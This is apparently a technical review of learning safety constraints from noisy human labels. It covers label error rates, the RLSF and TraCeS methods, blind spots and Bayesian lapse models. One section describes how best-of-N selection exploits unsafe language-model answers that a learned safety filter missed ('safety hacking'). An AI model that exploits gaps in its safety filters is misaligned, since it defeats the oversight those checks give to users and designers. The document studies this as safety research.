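| m = 0.30, f = 0.02 | 1.12 m | 1.70 m |
| m = 0.05, f = 0.20 | 1.38 m | every distance forbidden |
| m = 0.05, f = 0.05 | 1.30 m | 1.87 m |

Under the stricter rule, the lax labeller's misses move the boundary by only 4 centimetres instead of 18, but false alarms become the main problem. The nervous labeller marks a fifth of safe passes as unsafe. This puts the share of unsafe labels above the rule's limit of a tenth at every distance, so the robot may not pass anyone, even from across the room. Equal error rates also no longer leave the boundary unchanged, because they do so only when the cut is at one half.

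If m + f is below 1, the labels still rank the distances correctly, because a more dangerous distance always gets a larger share of "unsafe" labels. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy, concludes that the only difficulty is finding the threshold. A learner that knew m and f could compute the right threshold from the formula. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that without them, the labels alone are usually not enough to identify the right rule.

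A designer can at least check whether the two rates, m and f, differ. In the test proposed in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021), an expert picks out cases that are about equally likely to be safe or unsafe (η ≈ 1/2). If m and f are equal, a model fitted to the labels should give these cases a 50% chance of being labelled "unsafe". Otherwise the probability tends towards (1 − m + f)/2, which is 36% for the lax labeller and about 58% for the nervous one. However, such cases are hard to find, and the test depends on the expert recognising them.

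### What happens to the measured violation rate

Designers also use labels to measure how often a system breaks its constraint. If u is the share of behaviour that is truly unsafe, averaging the label formula over all behaviour gives a measured rate of

$$\tilde u=f+(1-m-f)\,u .$$

Suppose the lax labeller, with m = 0.30 and f = 0.02, watches 10,000 passes, of which 100 (1%) are unsafe. The labeller catches 70 of the unsafe passes and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. That makes 268 "unsafe" labels, covering about 2.7% of all passes, and only 26% of them are right.

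So a labeller can teach too loose a boundary and also make the system look nearly three times as dangerous as it is. The boundary is too loose because it depends on distances where safe and unsafe passes are about equally common, and there the labeller's misses outnumber the false alarms. The overall unsafe rate is too high because most behaviour is safe, and even a 2% error rate on safe behaviour produces many false alarms.

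Improvement then becomes hard to see. If training cuts the true violation rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from 2.7% to 2.1%, and at that point only about 3% of the "unsafe" labels are correct. The measured rate can't fall below f on average, however safely the robot behaves. With a cost budget of 1%, a program that compared raw labels with the budget would classify even a perfectly safe robot as over the limit, and would keep giving up reward without making the robot any safer.

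The bias reverses for a system that is often unsafe. The measured rate is too low whenever u exceeds f/(m + f), which is 6.25% here. A robot that behaves unsafely 20% of the time would have a measured rate of 15.6%. The same labels can therefore make a policy look safer than it is early in training, when violations are common.

### Optimisation finds what the labels missed

The calculations so far treat the system's behaviour as fixed, but a learner uses its estimated constraint to choose new behaviour, which changes how much each error matters. A robot with the lax labeller's limit of 1.12 metres will often pass at exactly that distance because it is the quickest route allowed, and 71% of passes at that distance are unsafe.

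The same thing can happen with errors that are much rarer. Among the 9,732 passes that the lax labeller called safe, 30 were unsafe, or about 0.3%. A robot that chose among them at random would seldom choose badly. A robot that looks for the fastest is more likely to choose an unsafe one, since a constraint only matters where breaking it pays. Suppose unsafe options make up a share ε of those accepted and always score highest. If the system draws N options independently and takes the best, it ends up with an unsafe one unless all N were safe, so the probability is

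$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

For ε = 0.1%, this is about 10% when N = 100, 63% when N = 1,000 and over 99% when N = 5,000. The lax labeller's 0.3% gives 95% at N = 1,000. Halving the miss rate to 15% would lower that only to 79%, so it is hard to offset a wider search with better labelling.

Unsafe options won't always score highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze less extreme cases in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In their setting, a language model produces N answers, a learned filter removes those it classes as unsafe, and the system returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. Unsafe answers that the filter misses stay in the pool, and selecting for high reward can then make the returned answer more likely to be unsafe than one picked from the pool at random.

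Whether adding candidates makes an unsafe choice more likely depends on the highest reward scores, which are hard to infer from averages. If extremely high scores are sufficiently more common among the unsafe answers that pass the filter than among the safe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 100% as the number of candidates, N, grows, however rarely the filter errs. This happened in one simulation even though the unsafe answers were worse than the safe ones, because the learned reward was noisier for them and greatly inflated a few of their scores. The share of unsafe choices rose from about 2% with one candidate to almost 100% with 8,192.

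A test on a real language model gave much milder results. With one reward model, increasing the number of candidate answers from one to 256 raised the share of unsafe choices from 9.1% to 13.4%. With another reward model and the same answers and filter, the share fell to 6.8%, because that model more often ranked a safe answer first. The figures are approximate because an automatic classifier labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, but the contrast is good evidence that a filter's miss rate alone doesn't determine how much harm optimisation will do.

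The theory also requires candidates to be drawn independently, whereas reinforcement learning keeps shifting the policy towards whatever scored well before. Wachi and colleagues think this might amplify errors more strongly, but their results don't establish it.

### Avoidance keeps false alarms alive

A learner that exploits a missed hazard keeps returning to it, which gives the labeller more chances to notice. With a miss rate of m = 0.3 and independent errors, the chance of five misses in a row is about 0.2%. But each return is another unsafe pass, and a labeller who overlooks the same hazard every time will never correct the mistake. A false alarm persists if the robot stops going wherever a person has said "unsafe", because no further labels arrive from there.

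If a learner closes a corridor after a single "unsafe" label, as the procedure for perfect labellers would, a completely safe corridor has only a 36% chance of staying open for 50 visits when f = 2%. Deciding by the majority of three labels helps, but with f = 20% the majority is still wrong for about 10% of safe corridors. Eleven labels per corridor would reduce this to about 1%, but a learner that stops visiting a corridor after three labels never collects the other eight.

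Researchers who study organisations call this the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against new and risky options.

The bias appears even if the learner only samples an option less after bad early results, rather than avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive and only once more otherwise. An early average of +1 shrinks on average to +1/6 because ten new results dilute it, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Over many learners, the final average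 is −0.141 and 58.7% end up below zero, even though each one only averaged the results it saw. The bias fades with continued sampling, which avoidance prevents.

Bayesian learners only partly avoid this bias. Denrell proves that if their prior is right, their beliefs are correct on average across learners. But in the bell-curve case, if learners take larger samples after a good start, most still end up with beliefs below that average, offset by a minority with beliefs well above it. If "good" means "safe", most robots would be somewhat too cautious and a few much too bold.

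The evidence that Denrell cites comes from experiments on people, executives' decisions and online product reviews. It supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how strong the effect would be in a robot. The strength should depend heavily on how the learner generalises. If the constraint is a single distance θ, a false alarm at 1.5 metres is weighed against all the "safe" labels at 1.4 and 1.6, which the robot can keep collecting. A flexible model that treats every corridor separately has no such evidence to correct the error.

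One remedy is for the learner to retry behaviour it has been avoiding, in case the label was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that learns a reward from people's scores for whole runs. It is optimistic about uncertain behaviour, so it tends to retry what it may have underrated. Retrying leads to a few poor runs when a learner is inferring a reward, but when it is inferring a constraint, retrying means entering places that a person has called unsafe, sometimes correctly. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off: protection against rejecting good options too early also makes a learner persist longer with bad ones. If a recording or faithful simulation of the avoided behaviour is available, the labeller can check the label without the learner having to retry the behaviour.

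## How can correct labels still mislead the learner?

A learner can put the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour in the wrong place even when every label is correct. A person may be right to mark a minute of driving "unsafe" although most of its seconds were harmless, but a program that applies that label to each moment will mislabel the harmless ones. Errors also arise when the labeller can see something the car can't. Two scenes may look identical to a car that can't recognise ambulances, while a person who sees an ambulance in one of them will rightly approve of driving on in one scene and object to it in the other. The program then attaches conflicting labels to the same description of the scene.

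### One verdict for many steps

In Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method by Chirra and colleagues, the labeller sees a whole run divided into segments and labels each segment safe or unsafe. A segment is labelled unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule over letting labellers count unsafe moments or use their own judgement because they expected those alternatives to produce less consistent labels.

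The rule translates directly into a likelihood. Let p(s, a) be the learner's estimate of the probability that action a in state s is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so

$$P(\text{segment safe})=\prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t).$$

Learning p by choosing the values that make the labels most probable fails on long segments. Suppose an untrained network gives every step a 50% chance of being safe. Over 500 steps the product of these probabilities is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so the model already predicts "unsafe" with near certainty, and training on an "unsafe" label changes almost nothing. If the network instead rates every step as almost certainly safe, a single "unsafe" label causes an enormous correction. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method for a few training steps, the corrections quickly either vanished or exploded.

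For a segment labelled unsafe, RLSF therefore replaces the correct probability, 1 − ∏p (the chance that at least one step was unsafe), with ∏(1 − p) (the chance that all of them were). The formula then splits into a separate term for each step, and each step takes its segment's label. Chirra and colleagues prove that the substitute loss, which training minimises, is never smaller than the original, so reducing it also limits the original. The limit can be very loose, though. With 500 steps that each have a 50% chance of being unsafe, the original loss for an unsafe segment is practically zero and the substitute is about 347.

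To see what the substitute converges to, let d_g be how often a given step occurs in segments labelled safe, and d_b how often it occurs in segments labelled unsafe. The part of the loss that involves this step is

$$-\,d_g\log p-d_b\log(1-p).$$

It is smallest where d_g/p = d_b/(1 − p), which gives

$$p_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}.$$

The estimate is the share of the step's appearances that fell in safe segments. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if this share is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

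### Safe steps among unsafe ones

With a perfect labeller, this rule can err in only one direction. A truly unsafe step never occurs in a segment labelled safe, so its d_g is 0 and it always gets the cost of 1 that it deserves. A truly safe step can occur in both sorts of segment, and it wrongly gets a cost of 1 if d_b exceeds d_g. For any policy, then,

$$\text{inferred cost}-\text{true cost}=\text{expected visits to safe steps with } d_b>d_g ,$$

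where later visits count for less if the costs are discounted. The right-hand side can't be negative. If a policy keeps the inferred cost within the budget, the true cost is within the budget too, and Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that is safe under the inferred cost is truly safe. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every step the policy might take.

The result is excessive caution, which increases with segment length. Suppose each of the other steps in a segment independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe. A safe step in a segment of k steps then gets the label "safe" with probability 0.99^(k−1). This is 50.5% at k = 69 and 49.98% at k = 70, so RLSF classifies every safe step as unsafe once segments have 70 or more steps. If the chance is 10% instead, this happens at 8 or more steps.

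Real violations tend to cluster, which helps because more segments then contain no violation. If the same 1% of unsafe steps arrives in blocks of ten, the learner still classes safe steps as safe until segments reach 694 steps. But real violations also have a typical run-up, and the learner is more likely to class those steps as unsafe than other safe steps. Suppose the robot that must stay at least 1.3 metres from a person starts each run at 4 metres, moves in and retreats, that its closest distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 metres, and that one label covers the whole run. Of the runs that pass through a distance x above 1.3 metres, a share of 1.3/x go on to break the limit. This share exceeds one half for every x below 2.6 metres, so even with every label correct, the learned limit is 2.6 metres, twice the true one.

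Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to shrink with more data or shorter segments, but their guarantee that the errors disappear covers only single-step segments. In the example, more runs of the same sort would change nothing. The learner needs runs in which the robot goes to 1.5 metres and turns back, and a robot that respects a limit of 2.6 metres won't produce any. Something similar may have happened in their experiments. When the program kept only the labels from about the last two rounds of data, its policy became too cautious. They attribute this partly to forgetting and partly to the policy avoiding places where it could have learned that its cost estimate was too high.

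### What the RLSF experiments tested

Chirra and colleagues ran RLSF on 11 simulated control tasks and three driving scenarios. They generated all the labels with a script that read the true cost function, and they list the lack of human labellers as a limitation.

In seven of the 14 tasks, one label covered the whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. Two of these, Point Circle and Car Circle, reward a simulated robot for driving round a circle while it stays between two boundary lines. The table compares RLSF with a standard algorithm that had access to the true cost, and with a simpler method that steers the policy towards runs labelled safe and away from the others.

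| Method | Point Circle: reward | Point Circle: violations | Car Circle: reward | Car Circle: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost known (best run) | 45.3 | 0.4% | 14.3 | 0.8% |
| RLSF (average of six runs) | 36.4 | 1.9% | 9.4 | 0.5% |
| Steering by labelled runs (average of six) | 36.2 | 11.4% | 5.2 | 6.2% |

RLSF clearly beats the simpler method on safety in Point Circle. The difference is less certain in Car Circle because the simpler method's violation rate varied so much between runs. RLSF earned about 80% as much reward as the known-cost algorithm in Point Circle and 65% as much in Car Circle. An overstated cost would produce such a shortfall, though comparing RLSF's average with the known-cost algorithm's best run exaggerates it.

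The violation rate of 1.9% doesn't contradict the proof, even though the budget in both tasks was zero. The proof applies to policies that comply with the inferred cost, and training doesn't always reach such a policy. Even the algorithm given the true cost broke the limit in 0.4% of steps. The proof also treats each step separately, whereas the experiments used a neural network, which applies what it learns about one state to similar ones.

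In the other seven tasks the script labelled every step, so they don't test the segment method. Four contain small obstacles that the robot touches only briefly. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments in one of these, Point Goal, the learned cost became far too high and performance dropped. In the three driving scenarios, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, so the learner could have learned nothing from the labels.

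Having people label single steps instead is hardly realistic. In Point Goal, the script labelled an average of 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million steps. At one step a second, a person would need 91 days of nonstop work to label them all.

To reduce the caution, Chirra and colleagues also tried adding a constant δ to the cost budget. In Car Circle, larger values of δ gave better results. But the guarantee holds only if δ is no larger than the amount by which the inferred cost exceeds the true cost, which nobody can measure without knowing the true cost. A designer who tunes δ to increase the reward therefore cannot tell when the policy has become unsafe.

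### What misses do to the guarantee

The proof needs d_g to be exactly 0 for every unsafe step, which is true only if the labeller never misses. A labeller with misses adds a second term to the equation:

$$\text{inferred}-\text{true}=\text{visits to safe steps with } d_b>d_g\;-\;\text{visits to unsafe steps with } d_g\ge d_b .$$

The conclusion can still hold when there is substantial random error. If the labeller misses each unsafe segment with the same probability m, independently of everything else, an unsafe step is labelled "safe" in a share m of its appearances. Its p_safe is then m, so RLSF still classes it as unsafe if m is below one half and there are enough labels. Long segments can help. If a segment contains two unsafe steps and the labeller independently overlooks each of them 30% of the time, the segment is labelled safe only 9% of the time. False alarms don't invalidate the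 guarantee either, since they only raise the inferred cost.

Having "enough labels" is a stronger condition than it sounds, because RLSF picks runs for their novelty and does not seek repeat labels. If the labeller misses a hazard the first time, that hazard counts as familiar from then on, and the labeller sees it again only when a run contains enough new states elsewhere.

RLSF can treat a hazard as safe if people usually overlook it. Suppose labellers fail to notice a loose cable 70% of the times the robot drives over it. With single-step labels, p_safe for that step tends to 0.7, and RLSF gives it a cost of zero. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of 0.7 more certain.

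Longer segments can hide this problem for a while. Early in training, when 1% of the other steps are unsafe and the labeller notices all of those, a 70-step segment that includes the cable gets the label "safe" only if the labeller misses the cable (probability 0.7) and the rest of the segment is clean (probability about 0.5). This happens 35% of the time, so RLSF classes the cable as unsafe, but only because of the other unsafe steps. Once the robot has learned to avoid the obvious dangers and only 0.1% of the other steps are unsafe, the segment is labelled "safe" 65% of the time. As the new labels come to outnumber the old ones, RLSF starts to class the cable as safe, while the robot seems to be getting safer in every other way.

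### Finding the step behind the verdict

RLSF blames every step in an unsafe segment, although a single bad one is enough to explain the label. The problem of working out which steps deserve the blame is called credit assignment. Low, Gong and Kumar approach it by returning to the product that Chirra and colleagues abandoned. Their program, TraCeS, reads a run step by step and keeps a running estimate of the probability that the run has not yet broken the constraint. Each step multiplies the estimate by a factor q_t between 0 and 1:

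$$P(\text{no violation by step } t)=\prod_{k\le t} q_k ,\qquad \text{cost of step } t=-\log q_t .$$

If the estimate drops from 0.95 to 0.10 at one step, that step has a factor of about 0.105 and a cost of about 2.25. If a step doesn't change the estimate, its cost is zero, even if the estimate was already low. So a harmless step that appears in many rejected runs can still have a factor near 1, provided it is also common in accepted runs. The estimate never rises, because Low and colleagues assume that a run can't undo a violation.

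They set a lower bound on the logarithm of each factor to keep the product from shrinking to zero. They also make the credit problem easier by collecting labels during each run. In most of their tasks, the labeller, again a script, reports every 20 steps whether the run is still acceptable. If the run was acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the cause lies between those steps.

This doesn't recover the true cost of each step, and Low and colleagues don't claim that it does. In their tests, a run became unacceptable once its total cost exceeded 25. The inferred cost tended to peak near where the total crossed this limit, even though the step that crosses it is no worse in itself than the high-cost steps before it.

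Li and colleagues have since used RLSF as a baseline for learning from comparisons, and Low and colleagues tested it against TraCeS on eight tasks. TraCeS kept the average true cost under 25 on all eight. RLSF did so on seven, often by a wide margin. In the easier of two Point Circle tasks, RLSF had an average cost of 1.6, compared with 16.2 for TraCeS, and earned slightly less reward. TraCeS earned more reward on six of the eight tasks, but on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, RLSF had both the higher reward and the lower cost.

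The exception was one of the Car Circle tasks, where RLSF's average cost was 33.8, with huge differences between runs. The script gave RLSF the same labels as TraCeS, based on the total cost so far. Under that rule a run can contain 25 unsafe steps and still count as safe, so unsafe steps are regularly labelled "safe", and the proof that RLSF errs only towards caution no longer applies. The labels followed the script's rule correctly, but RLSF assumes a different rule, under which many of them missed unsafe steps. This may not fully explain the result, because algorithms that knew the true cost also went over the limit on some tasks. But it does suggest that a designer should check that the labellers and the program use the same definition of an "unsafe" segment before worrying about the labellers' error rate.

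TraCeS depends on its intermediate labels too. With only one label at the end of each of 5,000 runs, its average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on two of four tasks and reached 50.8 on one of them. Low and colleagues also flipped some labels at random and describe the method as robust to moderate noise, but on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the average cost rose from 18.0 with correct labels to 33.9 with 5% of them wrong and 49.0 with 20% wrong.

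One small test compared TraCeS and RLSF using human feedback. A person watched a simulated running robot and marked a run as a violation if the robot fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs, the robot stayed upright in 67% of evaluation runs with TraCeS and 50% with RLSF. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and the TraCeS results had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

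Another option is to train the policy directly, without learning a cost function. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) do this in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, using recorded segments labeled safe or unsafe, and comparisons of how well the segments perform the task. Training makes the policy more likely than a reference policy to reproduce safe segments and less likely to reproduce unsafe ones. They report safer driving than with a method that learns separate reward and cost functions, including in a test with real human feedback. Their method avoids errors in a learned cost function but probably not the credit problem, since an unsafe label counts against every action in the segment, including the harmless ones.

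### When the labeller sees more than the learner

Even a correct label for each step isn't enough if the learner can't tell the steps apart. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) study agents that train in a simulator and then act in a world with features the simulator lacked. Their example is a car trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car's internal description of the scene is the same whether or not an ambulance is behind it, so the car confidently drives on either way.

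The labeller judges real situations, but the agent records each label under its own description of the situation, and several real situations can fit the same description. One description can therefore collect both "safe" and "unsafe" labels, all of them correct. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state-representation noise. They call a state, as described by the agent, a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that fit the description.

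By their definition, a single bad situation makes a blind spot, so one "unsafe" label proves that a blind spot exists, but no number of "safe" labels can prove that there isn't one. If an ambulance is present in 1% of the scenes that fit a description, there is a 37% chance that 100 labels in a row will all be "safe", and it takes 299 labels to bring that chance below 5%. If the designer initially thought there was a 10% chance of such a blind spot, then after 100 labels, all "safe", the chance is still 4%.

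Only a "safe" segment label is conclusive about single steps, because it means that every step in the segment was safe. If the learner lacks a relevant feature, even that label is inconclusive, and RLSF's guarantee fails even with a perfect labeller and single-step segments. Suppose the learner can't detect ambulances. Driving on is safe when there is no ambulance, which is usually the case, so the description "clear road, driving on" is labelled "safe" 99% of the time. RLSF therefore gives it a cost of zero, even when an ambulance is present.

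An "unsafe" label is conclusive only if the labeller raises no false alarms, and some kinds of feedback produce false alarms even when the labeller makes no mistake. For example, the labeller may demonstrate the task instead of judging the agent's actions, while the program records a possible blind spot wherever the agent would have acted differently. One driver may pass a pothole on the left and another on the right, and both may be fine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the resulting errors action-mismatch noise. These errors are more common with tolerant labellers, who accept more actions that differ from their own.

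To learn from such data, they first estimate whether each visited state is a blind spot, using the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which infers error rates and true labels together. When the feedback contains no action-mismatch noise, they fix the false alarm rate at zero. They then train a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabelled states. This can only work if blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive. For example, a car that has no concept of an ambulance may still detect a large vehicle of an unusual colour.

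The experiments used two simple games, with a program as the labeller. In Catcher, an agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It trained with only good fruit, then played a version where some fruit on the right half of the screen was bad, with a penalty of 100 for being directly under it. The agent couldn't see which fruit was bad. A strict labeller accepted only the best action, and a lenient one rejected only serious mistakes. The table shows how well the classifier found blind spots among states it had no labels for. The F1 score combines the share of real blind spots found with the share of warnings that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

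| Feedback | F1, strict labeller | F1, lenient labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the agent's action in random states | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Labeller's own action in random states | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations, with a verdict on every difference | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Corrections while the agent plays | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The states the labels came from mattered more than how many labels were wrong. Labels from random states gave by far the best results, with or without action-mismatch noise, but a person can't realistically judge a robot in randomly chosen situations. Someone demonstrating the game well keeps away from bad fruit, so the program gets no labels from the places where the agent is about to make a mistake. A person who corrects the agent sees those places, which is why corrections did better than demonstrations when the labeller was lenient.

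The agent then used the classifier to decide when to ask for help. In FlappyBird, a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, and in the altered version it lost 100 points for flying high near a copper pipe. The agent couldn't distinguish copper from steel. With the lenient labeller, an agent that always asked for help scored about 13, and one that never asked scored −316. The agent scored −125 and asked 14% of the time after learning from corrections, compared with −186 and 23% after learning from plain demonstrations.

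Having the labeller judge every difference between the demonstrator's actions and the agent's removes action-mismatch noise from demonstrations, so all the labels are correct. Yet with these labels the agent asked for help only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than if it had never asked. The demonstrator flew low towards the copper pipes, but flying a little higher at the early points would still have been acceptable, so the labeller correctly marked those states as acceptable. The agent then flew up without asking and reached dangerous heights that no demonstration had covered. With plain demonstrations, false alarms at the early points had made it ask for help while it was still low.

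## How does Bayesian inference allow for wrong labels?

When a label contradicts a possible limit, a Bayesian learner can lower that limit's probability instead of discarding it. The size of the reduction depends on the noise model. The simplest noise model gives every label the same chance of being wrong, while others make mistakes more likely near the limit. If there are several labellers, each may need a separate noise model.

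### A fixed chance of error

Suppose the robot must stay at least θ metres from a person and, before any labelling, θ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The labeller calls 3.5 metres safe, 1.5 unsafe, 2.5 safe and 4.5 unsafe. If the learner assumes labels are never wrong, the "unsafe" label at 4.5 leaves only θ = 5, but the "safe" label at 3.5 has already ruled out 5, so no value of θ fits all the labels.

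The flip model assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability ε, whatever the distance and independently of the other labels. If k(θ) of the n labels contradict a particular θ, then

$$p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\ \propto\ p(\theta)\,\varepsilon^{\,k(\theta)}(1-\varepsilon)^{\,n-k(\theta)} .$$

With ε = 0.1, the four labels give these results.

| θ | Labels that contradict it | Likelihood | Posterior |
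|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.5 unsafe, 4.5 unsafe | 0.0081 | 8.3% |
| 2 m | 4.5 unsafe | 0.0729 | 74.3% |
| 3 m | 2.5 safe, 4.5 unsafe | 0.0081 | 8.3% |
| 4 m | 3.5 safe, 2.5 safe, 4.5 unsafe | 0.0009 | 0.9% |
| 5 m | 3.5 safe, 2.5 safe | 0.0081 | 8.3% |

Each extra label that contradicts a limit makes that limit nine times less probable, because a label is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. A different ε would change the percentages, but 2 metres would remain the most probable limit as long as ε is below one half.

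The posterior also shows which label is probably wrong. The "unsafe" label at 4.5 metres is wrong if θ is 4 or less, which has a probability of 92%. The "safe" label at 2.5 metres is wrong if θ is 3 or more, which has a probability of 17%.

A natural next step is to ask about 4.5 metres again. If the labeller now says "safe", the probability of θ = 5 falls from 8.3% to 1%, and the probability of θ = 2 rises to 80%. If the labeller repeats "unsafe", both values end up at 45%. The labeller has then made either the same mistake twice or two different mistakes, at 2.5 and 3.5 metres, which are equally likely under the flip model. With a real person, the repeated mistake is probably more likely, because whatever misled them the first time may still be there.

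### Separate rates for misses and false alarms

The flip model assumes that misses and false alarms occur at the same rate. That is badly wrong for the lax labeller with m = 0.30 and f = 0.02. This labeller says "unsafe" at 70% of unsafe distances and 2% of safe ones, so an "unsafe" label multiplies the odds of danger by 35. A "safe" label multiplies the odds of safety by only 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3, so it takes three "safe" labels to cancel one "unsafe" label. For the nervous labeller with m = 0.05 and f = 0.20, a "safe" label is stronger evidence than an "unsafe" one. It multiplies the odds of safety by 16, while an "unsafe" label multiplies the odds of danger by 4.75.

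If the designer knows m and f, they go straight into the likelihood. Usually the designer doesn't, and has to treat them as two more unknowns with priors of their own. The usual choice for an unknown rate is a Beta distribution, whose density is

$$p(m)\ \propto\ m^{\alpha-1}(1-m)^{\beta-1},$$

with mean α/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The distribution is easy to update. If the labeller judges clips that the designer knows to be unsafe, each miss adds 1 to α and each hazard caught adds 1 to β.

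On ordinary clips nobody knows which labels are misses, but every candidate θ implies an answer. Let a be the number of misses the labeller must have made if θ is the limit, b the number of unsafe cases they caught, c the number of false alarms and d the number of safe cases they passed. Averaging the likelihood over all possible rates gives

$$p(\theta\mid y)\ \propto\ p(\theta)\;\frac{B(\alpha_m+a,\ \beta_m+b)}{B(\alpha_m,\beta_m)}\;\frac{B(\alpha_f+c,\ \beta_f+d)}{B(\alpha_f,\beta_f)},$$

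where B is the Beta function, which for whole numbers is B(i, j) = (i − 1)!(j − 1)!/(i + j − 1)!.

Suppose the limit is either 1 metre or 1.3 metres, with equal prior probability, and a labeller has judged 40 passes.

| Distance of the pass | "Unsafe" | "Safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 9 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.3 m | 4 | 6 |
| Over 1.3 m | 1 | 19 |

If the limit is 1 metre, the labeller missed one of 10 unsafe passes and raised five false alarms on 30 safe ones. If it is 1.3 metres, they missed seven of 20 unsafe passes and raised one false alarm on 20 safe ones. The labels could therefore come from a slightly nervous person with the shorter limit in mind, or from a lax one who overlooks breaches of the longer limit. With flat priors on the miss and false-alarm rates, the posterior is 58% for 1 metre and 42% for 1.3 metres, hardly different from the prior.

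Testing the labeller settles it much better. If they first look at 18 clips known to be safe and raise no false alarm, the prior on f becomes Beta(1, 19), and the probability of 1.3 metres rises to 79%. If they instead look at 18 clips known to be unsafe and miss none, the probability of 1 metre rises to 98%. The labels on the 40 passes are the same in every case, but the tests add information about m and f that those labels mostly lack. This works only if the labeller's error rates on the test also hold in ordinary work, and the radiologists' miss rate did not.

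If a flexible constraint doesn't assume in advance that short distances are the dangerous ones, the learner can swap "safe" and "unsafe" everywhere, replace m with 1 − f and f with 1 − m, and fit every label exactly as well. A prior that rules out m + f above 1 prevents this swap.

Researchers who study hearing and vision have used models of this kind for decades. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* fits a false positive rate and a miss rate together with a threshold and a slope, with Beta priors on the two rates. In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger put a prior on all four quantities, then look for the combination with the highest posterior probability. These models also account for some cases being harder than others, which m and f alone do not.

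### Errors that grow near the limit

People seldom confuse half a metre with a limit of 1.3, but they easily confuse 1.2 with it. A response curve describes both this and the occasional slip that has nothing to do with distance:

$$P(\text{label "unsafe"}\mid x,\theta)=f_0+(1-m_0-f_0)\,F\!\left(\frac{\theta-x}{s}\right),\qquad F(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The scale s sets how wide the zone of doubt is. The two floors, f₀ and m₀, are the false alarm and miss rates that remain in the most obvious cases. Psychologists call the whole curve a psychometric function and the floors lapse rates, though in yes/no tasks many of them call f₀ the guess rate. With θ = 1.3 metres, s = 0.1 metres and both floors at 2%, the labeller behaves like this:

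| Distance | Chance of "unsafe" | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.0 m | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| 1.2 m | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| 1.4 m | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| 1.6 m | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 3.0 m | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The curve has the same shape as the formula f + (1 − m − f)η(x), in which η(x) was the true share of unsafe passes at a distance. There, the curve slopes because some passes at 1.2 metres really are safe. Here, the limit is sharp, and the curve slopes because the labeller judges it imprecisely. Both cases produce the same pattern of labels, so a learner given only distances and labels can't distinguish them.

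Although lapses are rare, a single one can badly distort the fit if the model has no floors. Suppose the labeller hits the wrong key and marks a pass at 3 metres "unsafe". Without a floor, the curve above gives this label a probability of about 4 in 100 million. Widening the zone of doubt to s = 0.3 makes the label about 80,000 times more probable, so this one label pushes the fit strongly towards a larger s, which would mean that the labeller can barely judge distance. With a 2% floor, the label has a probability of about 2% under either value of s, so it has almost no effect on the fit.

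*The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) describes an observer who does six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task and has got all of the easiest trials right so far. On the last trial, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. That one trial cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the fit assumes no lapses, but the estimate is 1.062 if the fit allows a lapse rate of up to 6%.

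They then simulated hundreds of thousands of data sets with lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Assuming no lapses made the estimated slopes up to 30% too shallow and biased the thresholds by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. More data shrank the error bars but not the bias, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% interval. Fixing the lapse rate at a small number such as 2% worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of it.

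They proposed estimating the lapse rate together with the other parameters, under a prior that is flat from 0 to 6% and zero above that. They reported that this made the estimates essentially unbiased with enough trials, although their estimates of the lapse rate itself were poor because so few trials carry any information about it. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations. He confirmed that ignoring lapses distorts the estimates, but found systematic bias in thresholds and slopes even when the lapse rate was free to vary. The evidence for including a lapse rate is therefore strong, but whether estimating it removes the bias is disputed.

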